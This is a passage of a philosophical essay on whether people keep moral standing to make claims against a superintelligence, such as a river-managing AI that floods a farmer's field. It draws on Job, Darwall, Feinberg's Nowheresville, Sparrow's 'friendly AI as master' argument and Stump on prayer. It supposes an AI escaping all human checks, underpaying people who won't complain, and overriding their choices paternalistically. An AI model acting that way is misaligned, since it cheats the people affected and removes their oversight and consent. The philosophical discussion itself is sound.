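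The last step also has a problem of scope. Even if blaming yourself shows that you, like God, have authority over you, that doesn't explain why you should have any over your neighbour or over God. Lerm points out that authority normally has limits. A lecturer, for example, has authority over her own students, not over all students. Lerm thinks that inferring everyone's authority over everyone from one person's authority over himself is like deciding that all women drive badly because Sally scraped your car. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace has a different worry, which Lerm shares. If I must comply because I could demand the act of myself, your authority over me is no longer part of the explanation.

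These are good objections, and I doubt anyone could infer equality between God and human beings from people's feelings of guilt.

Ana still has a narrower authority to dispute charges against her. A superior that claims to hold her answerable, and not just to frighten her, has to treat her as able to judge whether a charge is fair. If it fined her for breaking a flood barrier she had never touched, she could rightly object. Job uses this authority when he tells his friends that he has done nothing to deserve his losses.

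This argument doesn't fully establish her standing, because the flood was neither a punishment nor an order. Being fit to judge what she is accountable for does not automatically make her a judge of what the system is accountable for. That requires either Darwall's last step or the separate claim that the field belongs to her.

### A God who makes actual demands

Divine command theorists, who hold that moral obligations come from God's commands, can also challenge Darwall's account. In *Does Darwall's Morality of Accountability Require Moral Realism?*, Evans (2021) shares Schaber's worry about the moral community, which for Darwall is an ideal rather than a real group of people. Evans doubts that an ideal community can bind anyone. A perfectly rational version of you might promise money to a climate charity, but if you have promised nothing, you owe the charity nothing. If God exists, by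 contrast, his demands are actual demands from an actual person. Evans suggests that when people make claims on one another in the name of the moral community, they may be making the demands that God wants them to make.

Evans follows the philosopher Robert Adams on the old question of whether God could make anything right by commanding it. Both hold that God's commands create obligations, but that God is necessarily good and his commands aim at a good that doesn't depend on them.

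Evans also concedes much to Darwall. He agrees that people must be able to recognise God's authority as legitimate, and that a God who punishes them must suppose that reasonable people would agree they deserved it. This means that being superior isn't enough to make an authority legitimate, but it falls short of giving people a right to an explanation. A parent can recognise a headteacher's right to draw up the timetable without having a right to hear the reasons for it.

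Even if Evans were right, it is hard to see how a superintelligence would inherit God's position. Evans's God is necessarily good, and people may owe him gratitude as the creator of every good thing they have. A system that manages a river is neither necessarily good nor the creator of every good thing, however well it manages the river. If people's authority over one another came from God, the authority behind Ana's claims would too, and the system would have no power to revoke it. A divine command theorist could tell the system this without inconsistency.

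### A God who needs no reason

Mark Murphy argues in *Divine Rationality, Divine Morality, and Divine Love* that an absolutely perfect being never intends evil, but may choose whether to promote the welfare of its creatures, and "needs no reason not to". Most defences of God against the suffering in the world look for a greater good that the suffering serves, or say that people couldn't expect to understand that good, but Murphy thinks neither is necessary.

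Murphy relies on a distinction between two sorts of reason. If you have a requiring reason to do something, you go wrong by not doing it, unless something more important gets in the way. A justifying reason makes it sensible to do the thing without making it a mistake not to. In his view, the welfare of creatures gives God only justifying reasons. A review of his book, *God's Own Ethics*, uses the example of malaria, which a perfect God could allow even if no greater good came of it.

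Murphy is addressing the problem of evil, not whether God has to explain himself. His view would still weaken Job's question considerably, because if God needed no reason to leave Job unprotected, he may not have had one to give. "I didn't have to protect you" would then be a complete answer, but God didn't tell Job this.

Luke Wilson, in *Murphy's Anselmian theism and the problem of evil*, replies that even if nothing requires God to help, God might still have most motivating reason to do so. This affects what we should expect from a good God, but it wouldn't give Job a claim, just as someone who is almost certain to buy you a drink doesn't thereby owe you one.

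The view does not fit Ana's case well. It depends on God's absolute perfection, which no computer system has, and it concerns help that God withholds, whereas Ana is complaining about water that the system put on her field. Murphy's God may not do just anything to his creatures, but the limit comes from his own perfection. In this respect he resembles the man who never treads on anyone's toes and is accountable to nobody for it. A theology in which God owed creatures nothing at all would make him more like Joel Feinberg's imagined sovereign, who owns all the rights there are.

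### Kind owners

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if computers got control, we might be lucky enough to be kept as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even this lucky outcome would be a disaster. Many people who worry about superintelligence want to make sure it is friendly, but Sparrow thinks this misses the point because a friendly superintelligence would still be our master.

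He takes his account of freedom from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, a republican in the old sense, who thinks that free people have no masters. For Pettit, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected, as they themselves see those interests. An agent can dominate without ever interfering. An owner who gives a dog the run of the house still dominates it, because the owner can end that freedom at any time.

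Laws interfere with people too, so Pettit needs to explain why a good state doesn't dominate its citizens. He answers that they can "more or less effectively contest" its decisions when these don't fit their interests or ideas. Sparrow sums this up by saying that power must be "hostage to reason". He means both that a government has to listen to reason and justify what it does in terms that citizens accept, and that citizens who remain unconvinced can stop it, and in the last resort overthrow it.

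A friendly superintelligence might be very good at asking people what they wanted and carrying out their decisions. But writers on superintelligence generally assume that such a system could get around any human attempt to limit its power. If so, nobody could coerce it, and people would be safe from it only because it didn't want to hurt them.

Sparrow doubts that designers could make a superintelligence unable to want to act against our interests, and he is unsure whether a machine with such fixed limits on its desires would be an agent. He also worries that its fixed idea of our interests might differ from our own.

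Pettit calls his rough test for domination the "eyeball test". Free citizens can look one another in the eye, without fear or flattery, because each knows that the others can't interfere with them at will. Sparrow thinks that people would fail this test with a superintelligence. They would have a strong incentive to pander to it, as cats and dogs work to please whoever feeds them. Ana, for example, might thank the river system more warmly than she felt. Sparrow concludes that if AI research might lead to superintelligence, we should reconsider whether to do it at all.

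### The same argument against God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, asks whether Sparrow's argument proves too much. If we should want to be free, and so want nothing to dominate us, then presumably we should also want there to be no God. Many people would find that hard to accept, including some who don't believe in God but would like to. Luck's argument requires only that God is at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the friendly machine, and could intervene, even if he never does, so it doesn't depend on the God of any particular religion.

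Luck then looks for a difference between God and a friendly superintelligence that would mean God does not dominate people. God's goodness is not enough, even if God would interfere only for good reasons. Sparrow has already said that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and Pettit counts paternalism as domination because the paternalist acts on his own view of your interests. Nor would it be enough for God to consult people before doing anything that affected them, such as flooding the world, because they still couldn't remove him from power if they disliked the result.

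Sparrow's doubt that a machine with fixed desires could be an agent doesn't help either. A perfectly good God can't want to do wrong, and people don't usually conclude that he isn't an agent. Luck adds that you are presumably incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet you are still an agent. Our relationship with God also fails the eyeball test, because nobody meets him as an equal.

Since none of the four differences works, anyone who is glad at the thought of God has to reject one of the premises. Luck suggests giving up the first, that we should want to be free, or at least qualifying it. Imagine that a friendly superintelligence gives people wonderful technology, and they become decadent and frightened. To protect their luxuries, they decide to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. If the system can never act against human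 interests, humanity destroys or dominates all sentient life, but if it can, it steps in before the attack. The second future is better, even though the system dominates us in it.

Luck concludes that we should want to be optimally free, meaning as free as possible given a dominator that interferes only when interfering is right. Parents are the everyday example. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should be able to dominate their children, because taking away that power would deprive the children of care and intimacy that matter more. Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator, but would try not to begrudge its existence if it were.

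The example is persuasive about power, but mainly because of the aliens. They have claims of their own against the people who are about to kill them, and the system could be acting on their behalf, much as Ana's neighbours could protest on hers. That is very different from interfering with people for their own good. The story also does not excuse the system from accounting for its actions, just as a general's good reasons do not excuse him from answering to the dead private's family.

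### Power and standing

Suppose Sparrow is right about all this, and nobody could ever check a superintelligence. People would then have lost their freedom in Pettit's sense, and with it the status of citizens who can look anyone in the eye. It is a separate question whether Ana would also have lost her authority to demand things of the system.

Sparrow says that we would be the superintelligence's slaves. Slaves often had no way to check their owners' power. If people lost a claim whenever they lost the power to enforce it, the most complete slavery would wrong its victims least, which is absurd. Slavery is an outrage because slaves keep their claims against their owners even though the owners can ignore them. So anyone who objects to a superintelligence as a master because it would wrong the people beneath it seems to assume that those people would keep their standing.

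They would lose security. Any *de facto* authority Ana had would depend on the system continuing to recognise it, and she could do nothing if it stopped.

Answerability involves responding to the other person's judgement of your reasons. An agent nobody can stop can really do this, though one might think it is only pretending. A constitutional court has no army, and a government that obeys its rulings could often ignore them and get away with it, at least for a while, yet we still say that the government answers to the court. Similarly, if Ana shows that the system used last year's crop prices, and it recalculates her payment, it has responded to her. It could also let a panel of local people suspend its plans for a week, even when it was sure they were wrong. As Sparrow would say, the system could abolish the panel whenever it liked. That is a reason to fear the system, but the panel's decisions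 would really count until it did so.

### Demands with nothing behind them

Anscombe thought that legislating requires superior power. If making demands required it too, Job could only plead with God, and Ana could only plead with a superintelligence.

Darwall follows John Stuart Mill, who also ties wrongdoing to punishment, but more loosely. Mill says that when we call an act wrong, we imply that the person ought to suffer for it somehow, whether through the law, other people's opinion or his own conscience. A superintelligence that nobody could arrest, and that didn't need anyone's good opinion, would escape the first two. It would still be subject to the third if it had something like a conscience, which is what Pufendorf's distinction depends on. If you hold someone answerable by getting him to see that he is at fault, then your words are a demand even without outside pressure, which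 only makes them harder to ignore.

So the system's strength matters less here than its capacity to recognise a fault as its own. Without that capacity, Ana's demand would be as pointless as one made to the river. Nobody knows whether a machine could feel guilt, but it might be enough for the system to be able to see that it had wronged her, admit this to her and put it right because it owed her that.

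Weak people often make demands of strong ones. A small girl can tell a large man to get off her foot. If he moves, he arguably shows more respect for her authority than he would have shown for a policeman's, since he has nothing to fear from her. He may still have moved because he was worried about her father. The river system might give way to Ana only because its developers trained it to keep farmers quiet. But a powerful agent's compliance is better evidence of respect when it isn't under pressure to comply.

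If pressure were impossible for ever, that seems more likely to change the people who make demands than to change what a demand is. A political prisoner who demands a trial may have no hope of one today, but the government could fall, or another country could take up his case. Nobody could ever put that kind of pressure on God for Job. Still, Job's speeches don't read like pleading, because he says what he thinks God owes him and keeps saying it when his friends tell him to stop. People could change, though, because if flattery sometimes worked and complaint never did, parents would presumably teach their children to flatter.

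### Having built it ourselves

Religious arguments for obedience often appeal to creation. Pufendorf thought that people should obey God partly out of gratitude, and Evans also mentions gratitude to the creator. The argument has a weakness even when applied to God. Lerm asks what to say to someone who isn't grateful, since telling him that he ought to be assumes the kind of obligation that the argument is meant to explain. A superintelligence could not appeal to creation at all, because people would have made it, whereas Job was made by God. If gratitude for one's existence created a duty to obey, the superintelligence would have to obey us.

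Even if a superintelligence were an agent capable of making and recognising claims, having built it probably would not by itself entitle people to its obedience. A middle-aged daughter owes her existence to her parents and may still refuse to eat their broccoli. Ana's claims don't depend on such an entitlement. They rest on what the superintelligence did to her field, and would be the same if it had arrived from another planet.

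Creating something may give the creator new duties, as having a child does. Satta, who criticises Murphy's arguments, quotes a passage in which Murphy denies that this is true of God. Even if Murphy is right about a perfect being, human developers are not perfect, and they would have duties both to the thing they made and to the people who had to live with it.

The more important difference is timing. Job never had a say in whether there would be a God, but people can still decide whether to build a superintelligence and what checks to put on it. Until they have built one, they can back their demands with laws, votes and money. If a company created a master that nobody could check, everyone who had to live under it would have a complaint against the company, whatever they could demand of the machine.

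If the system replied that human beings accepted its rule when they built it, that might be true of its developers but not of Ana, who was growing barley at the time and was never asked.

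## A world without rights, and a debt paid before it is claimed

Job thought that God owed him an answer. *The Nature and Value of Rights* (Feinberg, 1970) describes people who would never think that anyone owed them one. They live in Nowheresville, an imaginary place much like the real world except that hardly anyone has rights. Feinberg makes it as attractive as he can in other ways, so that readers can see what is wrong with a world that lacks only rights. A superintelligence might make such a world even more attractive, and people like Ana could be very comfortable in it without any standing.

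### Building Nowheresville

Feinberg first gives the people of Nowheresville as much benevolence, sympathy and pity as human nature allows, and they help one another at least as much as we do. He then adds duties to satisfy Immanuel Kant, who thought that an act has moral worth only if the person does it from duty.

Feinberg can include duties in Nowheresville without including rights because people now use the word "duty" for anything they must do, whatever the reason. It originally meant something due to somebody, such as a debt, which the creditor has a right to collect, but Feinberg lets in only duties that nobody else can claim. Drivers in Nowheresville stop at red lights because the law requires it. If a driver runs a light and hits another car, he has broken the law, but he has not wronged the other driver, who has no grounds for complaint. People also give to charity, as they should,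 though no particular poor person can claim the money. Some have very exacting consciences, like the character in a Malraux novel who gives all his poison to his fellow prisoners so that they can avoid being burned alive. He thinks it is his duty, but he probably doesn't think they have more right to the poison than he has.

A directed duty is one owed to a particular person, so breaking it wrongs that person. Nowheresville now has plenty of duties, but people there owe none of them to one another.

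Feinberg next allows rewards in his world without rights. Teachers give good students good marks, and masters reward servants who have worked especially well. These rewards are fitting in the way that laughter is a fitting response to a joke. A servant is grateful for a reward but has no grounds for complaint if he doesn't get one, because his master never owed it to him. Feinberg compares this with tipping, which began as a free gift for zealous service, and remarks that this would be hard to explain to a New York cab driver, who thinks he is owed a tip.

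Property, promises and contracts seem to need rights, so Feinberg brings them in through what he calls a "sovereign right-monopoly". People in Nowheresville buy, lend, promise and marry, but they owe all the resulting duties to God or to some ruler. He adapts the idea from Thomas Hobbes, whose sovereign can harm his subjects without wronging them because he owes it only to God to treat them well. Similarly, someone who dents a borrowed car wrongs its owner, not the car. Hobbes's subjects had rights against one another, but in Nowheresville a man who doesn't repay a loan wrongs only the sovereign.

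Feinberg finds traces of this in real life. Some religious tracts say it takes three to marry, which suggests that husband and wife each make their vows to God, and that an unfaithful husband wrongs God alone. Feinberg also describes a small boy who has kicked his brother. The boy will happily apologise to his father but bitterly resents having to apologise to his brother, because that would mean admitting that his brother is someone he can wrong.

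### What nobody there does

Feinberg thinks the most conspicuous thing missing from Nowheresville is the activity of claiming. Mistreated people there may use force or trickery to get what they want, but they never demand it as their due.

Feinberg distinguishes making claim to something from claiming that something is so. Anyone can claim that an umbrella is yours, but only you or your representative can claim the umbrella. To have a claim is to be in a position to make claim to something, and you can have one without using it or knowing about it. So Feinberg would agree with Darwall that Ana could have a claim while she was asleep. He also recognises a weaker sense, in which someone has a claim if her case is good enough to deserve a hearing, even if it fails.

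Feinberg says that claiming "gives rights their special moral significance". People who think of themselves as having rights can look others in the eye and feel in some basic way equal to anyone. He suggests that human dignity may be "the recognizable capacity to assert claims". If so, Ana keeps her dignity even if she never makes a claim. But he also says the *activity* of claiming makes for self-respect, and people would do much less of it if the system settled everything first.

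His remarks about when people should claim their rights help to reconcile these. He thinks people should assert their rights when somebody challenges them, withholds what is theirs, or doesn't sufficiently acknowledge that it is theirs. Keeping quiet then is "spiritless or foolish", but insisting loudly when a calm statement would do is boorish. It follows that someone whose rights others respect without prompting doesn't need to claim them to maintain her self-respect. Crooked Timber's *Self-respect, justice and black resistance* (2020) describes oppressed people who demand justice even when they are unlikely to get it, because oppression can make them doubt their equal status and the demand affirms it. A prompt payment need not make anyone doubt her status, though it might if it came with a patronising note.

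According to *Feinberg, Joel* (2015), a blogger's summary of the paper, Feinberg added a postscript clarifying that the people of Nowheresville do have rights but don't know it. This fits Darwall's view that authority doesn't depend on anyone's using it. It also means our world could more easily become like Nowheresville, since people would only have to forget their rights.

### An AI that owes everything to its developer

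Suppose the company that built the river system trained it to treat farmers well, and the system owes this good treatment only to the company. One spring it mistakenly pays Ana half of what it should. It reports the error to the company, which corrects the fault, and the system considers the matter closed. It could tell the company what King David told God after he had killed Uriah: "to Thee only have I sinned". Ana, like the dented car, has been harmed but has no claim against the system.

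The arrangement would be worse for Ana if the company wanted to stop paying. If the system's duty to compensate her is owed to the company rather than to Ana, the company can release the system from it. After a bad year, the company could tell the system not to pay, and the system would then breach no duty by flooding her field without compensating her. The company might be doing wrong, but Ana would have no grounds to complain to the system that flooded her field.

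Feinberg's sovereign has deputies who give orders and punish disobedience, always in the sovereign's name. A river system could likewise order drivers off a road in the company's name, without making any demand of its own. Darwall's argument about the sergeant and the private would then apply to the company instead of the system.

Whether an AI that owed its duties only to the law would be safer depends on the law. Darwall points out that the victim decides whether to sue for compensation, whereas the state decides whether to prosecute a crime, even one committed against her. If the AI answered only to something like the criminal law, a prosecutor could pursue it for the flood, or drop the case, without asking Ana. If the law also allowed her to sue for damages, the AI would owe something to her, and she would no longer be in Nowheresville.

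The company could also try to give people rights by contract. Feinberg considers this solution for the three-party marriage. When John promises God to be faithful, Mary might acquire a right as a beneficiary, as she would if he named her in a life insurance policy. Feinberg thinks this is needlessly cumbersome for marriage, which is a relation between two people, but it suits AI better because the company, the system and Ana are three parties. The company could promise that its system will compensate anyone it floods, and agree that those people may enforce the promise. These rights would be well worth having, but the company might reserve the power to revoke them, much as John can usually replace Mary as his beneficiary while he is alive. On Darwall's account, the company can't withdraw Ana's basic authority, because that authority didn't come from the company.

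People with no rights against such a system might suffer more than the inhabitants of Nowheresville. A teacher at Pomona College asks, in class notes on Feinberg, whether those inhabitants think that God or the state has rights they lack, or have no idea of rights. If they think that others have rights and they don't, they will see themselves as inferior. It is less clear that people who have never heard of rights must lack self-respect. Ana and her neighbours would know what rights were and that the company held them all.

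### Tuck pays on Monday

Feinberg uses two characters, Nip and Tuck, to explain what a right adds to a duty. Tuck has a duty to Nip because Nip has a claim against him. The duty binds Tuck, but Nip can choose whether to insist on it, complain if Tuck fails to fulfill it, or release him from it.

Suppose Tuck owes Nip 100 dollars, due on Friday, and pays him on Monday, before Nip asks for it. It would be very odd to say that Tuck had damaged Nip's rights. Nip no longer has a claim to this 100 dollars because Tuck has satisfied it, and if Nip lends him another 100 tomorrow, he will have another claim just like it. Good debtors pay before anyone chases them. Many employees never have to demand their wages, but they still have a right to them, unlike the servants of Nowheresville.

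Tuck's case is perhaps the best argument that anticipating a claim does not weaken the claimant's standing. If paying early did weaken it, honest debtors would harm a creditor's standing more than debtors who made him beg. How Tuck knew when to pay does not seem to matter. He might have written the date in his diary, noticed that Nip looked worried about the rent, or been a superintelligence that had predicted to the minute when Nip would ask. If the system paid Ana because it owed her the money, it did what Tuck did.

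Nip does lose an opportunity, because he might have heard on Wednesday that Tuck's car had broken down and told him to keep the money. According to the same blog summary, Feinberg later suggested that something would be wrong with a world in which everyone unerringly did their duty and enforced their rights. People can be magnanimous about a debt only if they have a right they can choose not to enforce. Once Tuck has paid, Nip can still give him 100 dollars, but that would be a present, and Tuck might be too proud to take it. If everybody paid early, nobody would have the chance to forgive a debt. That would be a pity, but Nip would still have his authority even if he had no occasion to use it.

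Early payment isn't always welcome. Some mortgage lenders charge borrowers for repaying early, because they were counting on the interest. Nip might want his 100 dollars on Friday and not before, because his brother borrows any cash he sees lying around. A debtor who pays early should be ready for the creditor to tell him he ought to have waited.

### Four ways to part with 100 dollars

Tuck might hand over the money because he owes it. In that case, if Nip had told him on Sunday to forget the debt, Tuck would have kept the money. If Tuck had miscounted and given Nip only 80, and Nip had complained, Tuck would have apologised and handed over another 20. Nip says nothing, but Tuck's conduct still depends on what Nip could have said.

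Suppose instead that Tuck calls the money a gift. If he means this literally, he still owes Nip 100 dollars on Friday. More likely he wants Nip to expect nothing further, so he is settling his debt while denying that he had one. Nip gets the same money, but if it's a gift, he has no grounds to complain if he receives only 80 dollars, and Tuck may expect a favour in return. Firms sometimes do something similar when they compensate a customer but call it a goodwill payment. The customer gets the money, but the firm hasn't admitted that it owed her anything, which may matter the next time something goes wrong.

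Or Tuck might notice that Nip has a toothache and is putting off the dentist. He spends the 100 dollars on an appointment, which does Nip more good than the cash would have. If Nip says he would rather have the money, and Tuck cancels the appointment and pays him, Tuck has only made a clumsy offer. If Tuck refuses because he thinks the tooth matters more, he has made himself Nip's trustee, like the river system that locked Ana's compensation in a pension. He still owes Nip 100 dollars, even though he may well be right about the tooth.

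In the oddest case, Nip releases Tuck from the debt on Sunday and Tuck pays on Monday anyway. This might only be pride, since many people hate being let off. If so, Tuck can accept that he no longer owes anything and offer the money as a present, which Nip can hand back. But Tuck might think he still owes the money whatever Nip says, and push it back through the letterbox each time Nip returns it. This Tuck never cheats anyone, but he would fit in well in Nowheresville because he gives Nip no say over the debt. Feinberg accepts that some duties work like this. If the criminal law also requires what Tuck owes Nip, Nip can't release him from his duty to obey the law, though he could release him from an ordinary loan between friends.

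### Refusal, release and complaint

These cases suggest that standing survives if the recipient's refusal, release or complaint would change what the agent does. Nip doesn't have to do any of these things. He can take the money without thinking about it, and his standing survives as long as Tuck would have responded if he had objected or released him from the debt. This is why paying early is usually harmless, but paying the dentist may not be.

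Strictly speaking, only Nip's *de facto* authority survives, meaning his standing in his actual dealings with Tuck. An agent that fails the test does not recognise others' standing, but it has not eroded it.

Not every complaint should succeed. If Nip lent Tuck 100 dollars but mistakenly insists it was 200, Tuck doesn't have to pay the extra 100. But if Nip has a claim in Feinberg's weaker sense, a case that deserves a hearing, Tuck should check his records and tell Nip what he found. Just listening to Nip complain wouldn't be enough. Darwall makes this point about Zimbabwean dissidents who were victims of Robert Mugabe, then the country's president. To acknowledge their complaint, Mugabe would have had to accept that their resentment was warranted, blame himself and communicate this to them.

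A more serious difficulty is that people in Nowheresville could pass the test. Darwall imagines that they think it wrong to step on people's feet unless the people don't mind. If Bella told them that she didn't mind, they would act differently. But they would treat her words only as evidence of what she wanted, and if they could already tell from her face, her words would add nothing. Consent is different because the person who gives it has the authority to release someone, as Bella did when she gave Arnold permission.

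To tell the difference, we need cases in which what someone says doesn't match what would be best for him. Suppose Nip tells Tuck to keep the money, and Tuck knows that Nip badly needs it. If Nip's words are only evidence of what would be good for him, they are poor evidence and Tuck should pay. If they release Tuck from the debt, he no longer owes the money, though if he is decent he will ask whether Nip is sure. Or suppose Tuck is certain that Nip would release him, but Nip hasn't done so. Tuck still owes the 100 dollars, though it is harder to say whether a prediction could replace a release if Nip were unable to speak.

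An agent could also pass for a reason that has nothing to do with Nip's authority. Rule consequentialists think people should follow the rules that have the best results. The best rules about promises and loans probably allow creditors to release debtors, as Darwall notes about promises. A rule consequentialist would therefore respect Nip's release even if ignoring it would do more good that day, but he would do so because the rule is useful. A company could train its system to treat farmers on the same basis. Ana might never notice, and it isn't obvious how much she should mind, but her releases would count only while a rule respecting them remained useful.

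The test doesn't suit every right. Pomona College's *Claiming and rights* points out that children and animals can't make claims or control other people's duties, and that nobody of sound mind would want to waive the right not to be tortured. According to other notes from Pomona College, we might as well describe that right as a duty not to torture people. This seems to go too far, because even if the power to release others from the duty doesn't matter here, the victim has a complaint against the torturer that a horrified bystander doesn't have.

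On the Will Theory, one of the two dominant theories of rights, having a right means being able to enforce or waive someone else's duty (Nieswandt, *Authority and Interest*). The test is close to that theory and, like it, works best for things like debts and compensation. Valentini (2023) argues in *Rethinking moral claim rights* that "claim right" has several possible meanings and is a bad way to pick out one distinctive moral position. If she is right, asking whether Nip can cancel the debt is probably more useful than asking whether he has a claim right to the money.

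### Ana sends the money back

Ana could refuse the 40,000 dollars because she would rather have the silt cleared and the field reseeded. The system might have a good reason not to do this, perhaps that it would cost three times as much, but it would still have to take the money back and discuss the matter with her. If it instead paid her again the next morning, it would be acting like Tuck at the letterbox.

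She could also release the system from the debt. Her cousin lives in the town, and she is so relieved about his house that she tells the system to keep the money. The system predicts that she will regret this in February, when the tractor needs a new gearbox. It can warn her, and if she hesitates it can offer to wait a week. But paying for the gearbox in February without asking her would overrule her decision.

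Or she could complain that the payment covers her barley but not the broken drains under the field. If she is right, the system should pay for the drains and admit that it missed them. But if it foresaw this complaint and knew it was valid, it should already have paid for them. A system that predicted demands rather than what it owed could pay each farmer the smallest sum she wouldn't dispute. For the same damage, Ana's argumentative neighbour might get 45,000 dollars and a shy one 20,000, and nobody would complain. The system might even pass the test, since it would pay the shy farmer properly if she spoke up. It would still be cheating her, just as Tuck would be cheating Nip if he paid 80 dollars because he knew Nip was too polite to count.

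Suppose the system knows for certain that Ana will keep the money and say nothing. It might then see no point in giving her a way to return it. John Locke imagined a man who wakes up in a locked room with someone he has longed to talk to. He stays gladly and never tries the door, but he isn't free to leave. Ana would likewise be happy with the payment but have no power to refuse it, however accurately the system had predicted that she wouldn't want to.

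Sending back a dollar wouldn't tell her much, because a system that was only pretending to be respectful would accept it. She would learn more from what had happened when other farmers refused large payments or complained about something that was expensive to put right.

### Whether criticism would do

Feinberg may be wrong about self-respect even if he is right about claiming. Pomona College's *Claims and self-respect* objects that people in Nowheresville can criticise one another for breaking duties, and asks why that wouldn't be enough for self-respect. They would presumably be much quicker to criticise a driver who hit them than one who hit a stranger, which looks like sticking up for themselves.

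In a class recorded by Pomona College, one student answered that people who make claims are defending themselves, while critics are defending the duty. The teacher admired this answer but wasn't convinced, because the criminal law works much like criticism. The state prosecutes and the victim has no control over the case, yet he didn't think this would damage his self-respect if somebody robbed him. In another class there, a student brought up the victims' rights movement, which objects to victims having no say in prosecutions. The teacher still thought his objection had force, but said he increasingly saw why it mattered that people in Nowheresville can't think of anything as their own.

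Part of the disagreement is probably about what self-respect means. *What's a Woman Worth?* describes a kind called "recognition self-respect", which includes regarding yourself as having basic moral rights and being unwilling to stand for their violation. People in Nowheresville have no idea of rights, so they lack this kind by definition. If self-respect just means refusing to let people mistreat you, a fierce critic has plenty of it even without an idea of rights.

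Even if criticism is enough for self-respect, it doesn't give anyone control over what others owe. Ana could criticise the flood, but so could a distant newspaper columnist, and the system could learn from both. The columnist couldn't accept 35,000 dollars in settlement or release the system from its obligation. Another student at Pomona College said she would be content with conventional rules for holding people to their contracts, even without moral rights. The teacher replied that rules which let her make claims would already give her legal rights. A legislature could give Ana such rules even if philosophers still disagreed about Feinberg.

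### Teams without rights

The philosopher Craig Ihara, who defends a Confucian view, doubts that a good community needs individual rights, and uses team sports as one of his examples. A basketball player who never passes is letting his team down. His teammates can tell him so, and the coach can take him off. But it would be strange for a teammate to say that he had a right to the ball. Players have roles that come with duties, and they can value themselves and one another as members of the team without thinking about who has a claim against whom. Confucians think that families and whole societies can work this way, and perhaps a valley run by a superintelligence could too.

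This is a good reply to the idea that people need rights in order to respect themselves, since nobody thinks basketball players are servile. But a player who gives up a shot shares in his team's win, whereas Ana gained nothing from losing her barley unless someone she cared about lived in the town. People tend to ask what others owe them when they have lost something for somebody else's benefit. Players also have rights, though they don't mention them during the game. A professional club owes its players wages, and a player who punches a teammate violates his rights.

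A Confucian could answer that a decent valley would look after Ana without making her claim anything, and that people who keep citing their rights spoil the trust that makes a community decent. This is partly true, and a couple who argue about their rights over the washing-up probably don't get on well. But someone can have a right without bringing it up. Nip and Tuck could be old friends who never talk about money, and Nip could still ask for his 100 dollars if the friendship ended.

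Confucians didn't expect people to always perform their roles well. They thought a good minister should remonstrate with a ruler who was going wrong, but for the sake of good government and not to claim anything for himself. A farmer whose land the ruler had taken would want to make a claim of his own. In Ana's valley, the superintelligence would be coach and referee as well as the strongest player. If it treated her badly, a purely Confucian Ana could tell it only that it was letting the team down.

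## Prayer to a God who already knows

Tuck might guess when Nip will want his money, but many religious people address petitionary prayers to a God who, they believe, knows everything they will ever want. Ana's river system acts before she can speak, which raises a worry about what that does to her. Believers have the opposite problem of explaining why a God who could always act first would ever wait for people to ask.

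### Why anyone would ask

*Petitionary Prayer* (Stump, 1979) starts with the first three requests of the Lord's Prayer: that people treat God's name as holy, that God's kingdom come and that his will be done on earth. The New Testament seems to promise all of this anyway, so asking for it seems pointless. But if God has not yet decided, it is alarming to think that the outcome could depend on whether Jimmy Carter, then the American president, asks for it.

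Stump turns the puzzle into an argument against all petitionary prayer. She uses thirteen steps, but the main ones are these:

1. A perfectly good God who knows everything and can do anything improves the world whenever that is logically possible, and makes it worse only if that is logically necessary.
2. It is always possible for such a God to improve the world, and never necessary for him to make it worse.
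3. Whatever people pray for would make the world either better or worse.
4. If it would make the world worse, God won't do it even if they ask. If it would make the world better, he will do it even if they don't.
5. So asking makes no difference, and petitionary prayer is pointless.

Some prayers, such as a small boy's prayer for a jack-knife, look too trivial for the third step. Stump replies that the knife would make the boy happier, or that getting it might give him and his neighbours the wrong idea of what prayer is for.

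The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas answered this puzzle by saying that people pray to obtain what God has planned to give them through prayer, not to change his plan. Stump finds this unhelpful because it doesn't explain why God would include prayers in the plan when he could simply give people the same things without being asked.

### The teacher on the telephone

Stump's own answer depends on the Christian belief that God wants to be friends with people. Friendship between a Rockefeller child and a child from a slum is hard enough, she says, and friendship with an all-powerful and perfect being must be far harder. The weaker friend might copy the stronger one in everything and lose any tastes or will of his own. Or he might treat his friend as a "personal power source", as the spoilt relatives of a king do. Stump thinks God can't prevent this just by deciding that the friendship will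 go well, because even an omnipotent being can't make somebody love him freely.

Asking helps with both dangers. Someone who prays for help admits that he needs it and depends on God for it. If he gets it, he knows whom to thank, and since he can never be sure of getting it, he is less likely to become arrogant. To show how asking protects him from being dominated, Stump describes a teacher who notices that a student is putting off a term paper.

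If the student asks for help organising his time, the teacher can give it, provided he would do the same for other students. But suppose the student doesn't ask, and the teacher rings him at home with a ready-made schedule. The student will probably say something like "Who asked you?" or "Mind your own business", replies Stump calls "healthy and just". If he meekly accepted the schedule, he would take a first step towards becoming the teacher's lackey. A much stronger friend should therefore give at least some kinds of help only when the weaker one asks.

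So Stump rejects the second step of the argument. If giving people everything unasked would damage them or their friendship with God, even God can't always improve the world by giving them more. Prayer acts as a buffer, keeping enough distance between God and the person who prays for them to be friends.

The example is convincing, but it depends on why the teacher rings. Managing his own time is part of what the student is supposed to be learning. If the teacher had rung to say the deadline was now Tuesday, or that the library was on fire, it would have been strange for the student to reply, "Who asked you?"

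### The test of an answered prayer

If somebody prays for rain and it rains, that may be a coincidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Petitionary Prayer*, philosophers usually say that God has answered a prayer only if he did what the person asked at least partly because of the prayer, and it wouldn't have happened otherwise.

Pickup (2018), in *Answer to Our Prayers*, works out when a request could make this difference to a God who always chooses the better outcome. Let *m* be the value of giving something unasked, *n* the value that the request adds, and *v* the value of not giving it. The request makes the difference only if *m* ≤ *v* and *m* + *n* > *v*. Suppose that leaving Stump's student alone is worth 5, giving him a schedule unasked is worth 3, and his asking adds 4. The teacher should wait, because 3 is less than 5, but should help if the student asks,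 because 7 is more than 5. If the student is drowning, pulling him out is worth far more than leaving him alone, so the teacher should do it whether or not he calls for help.

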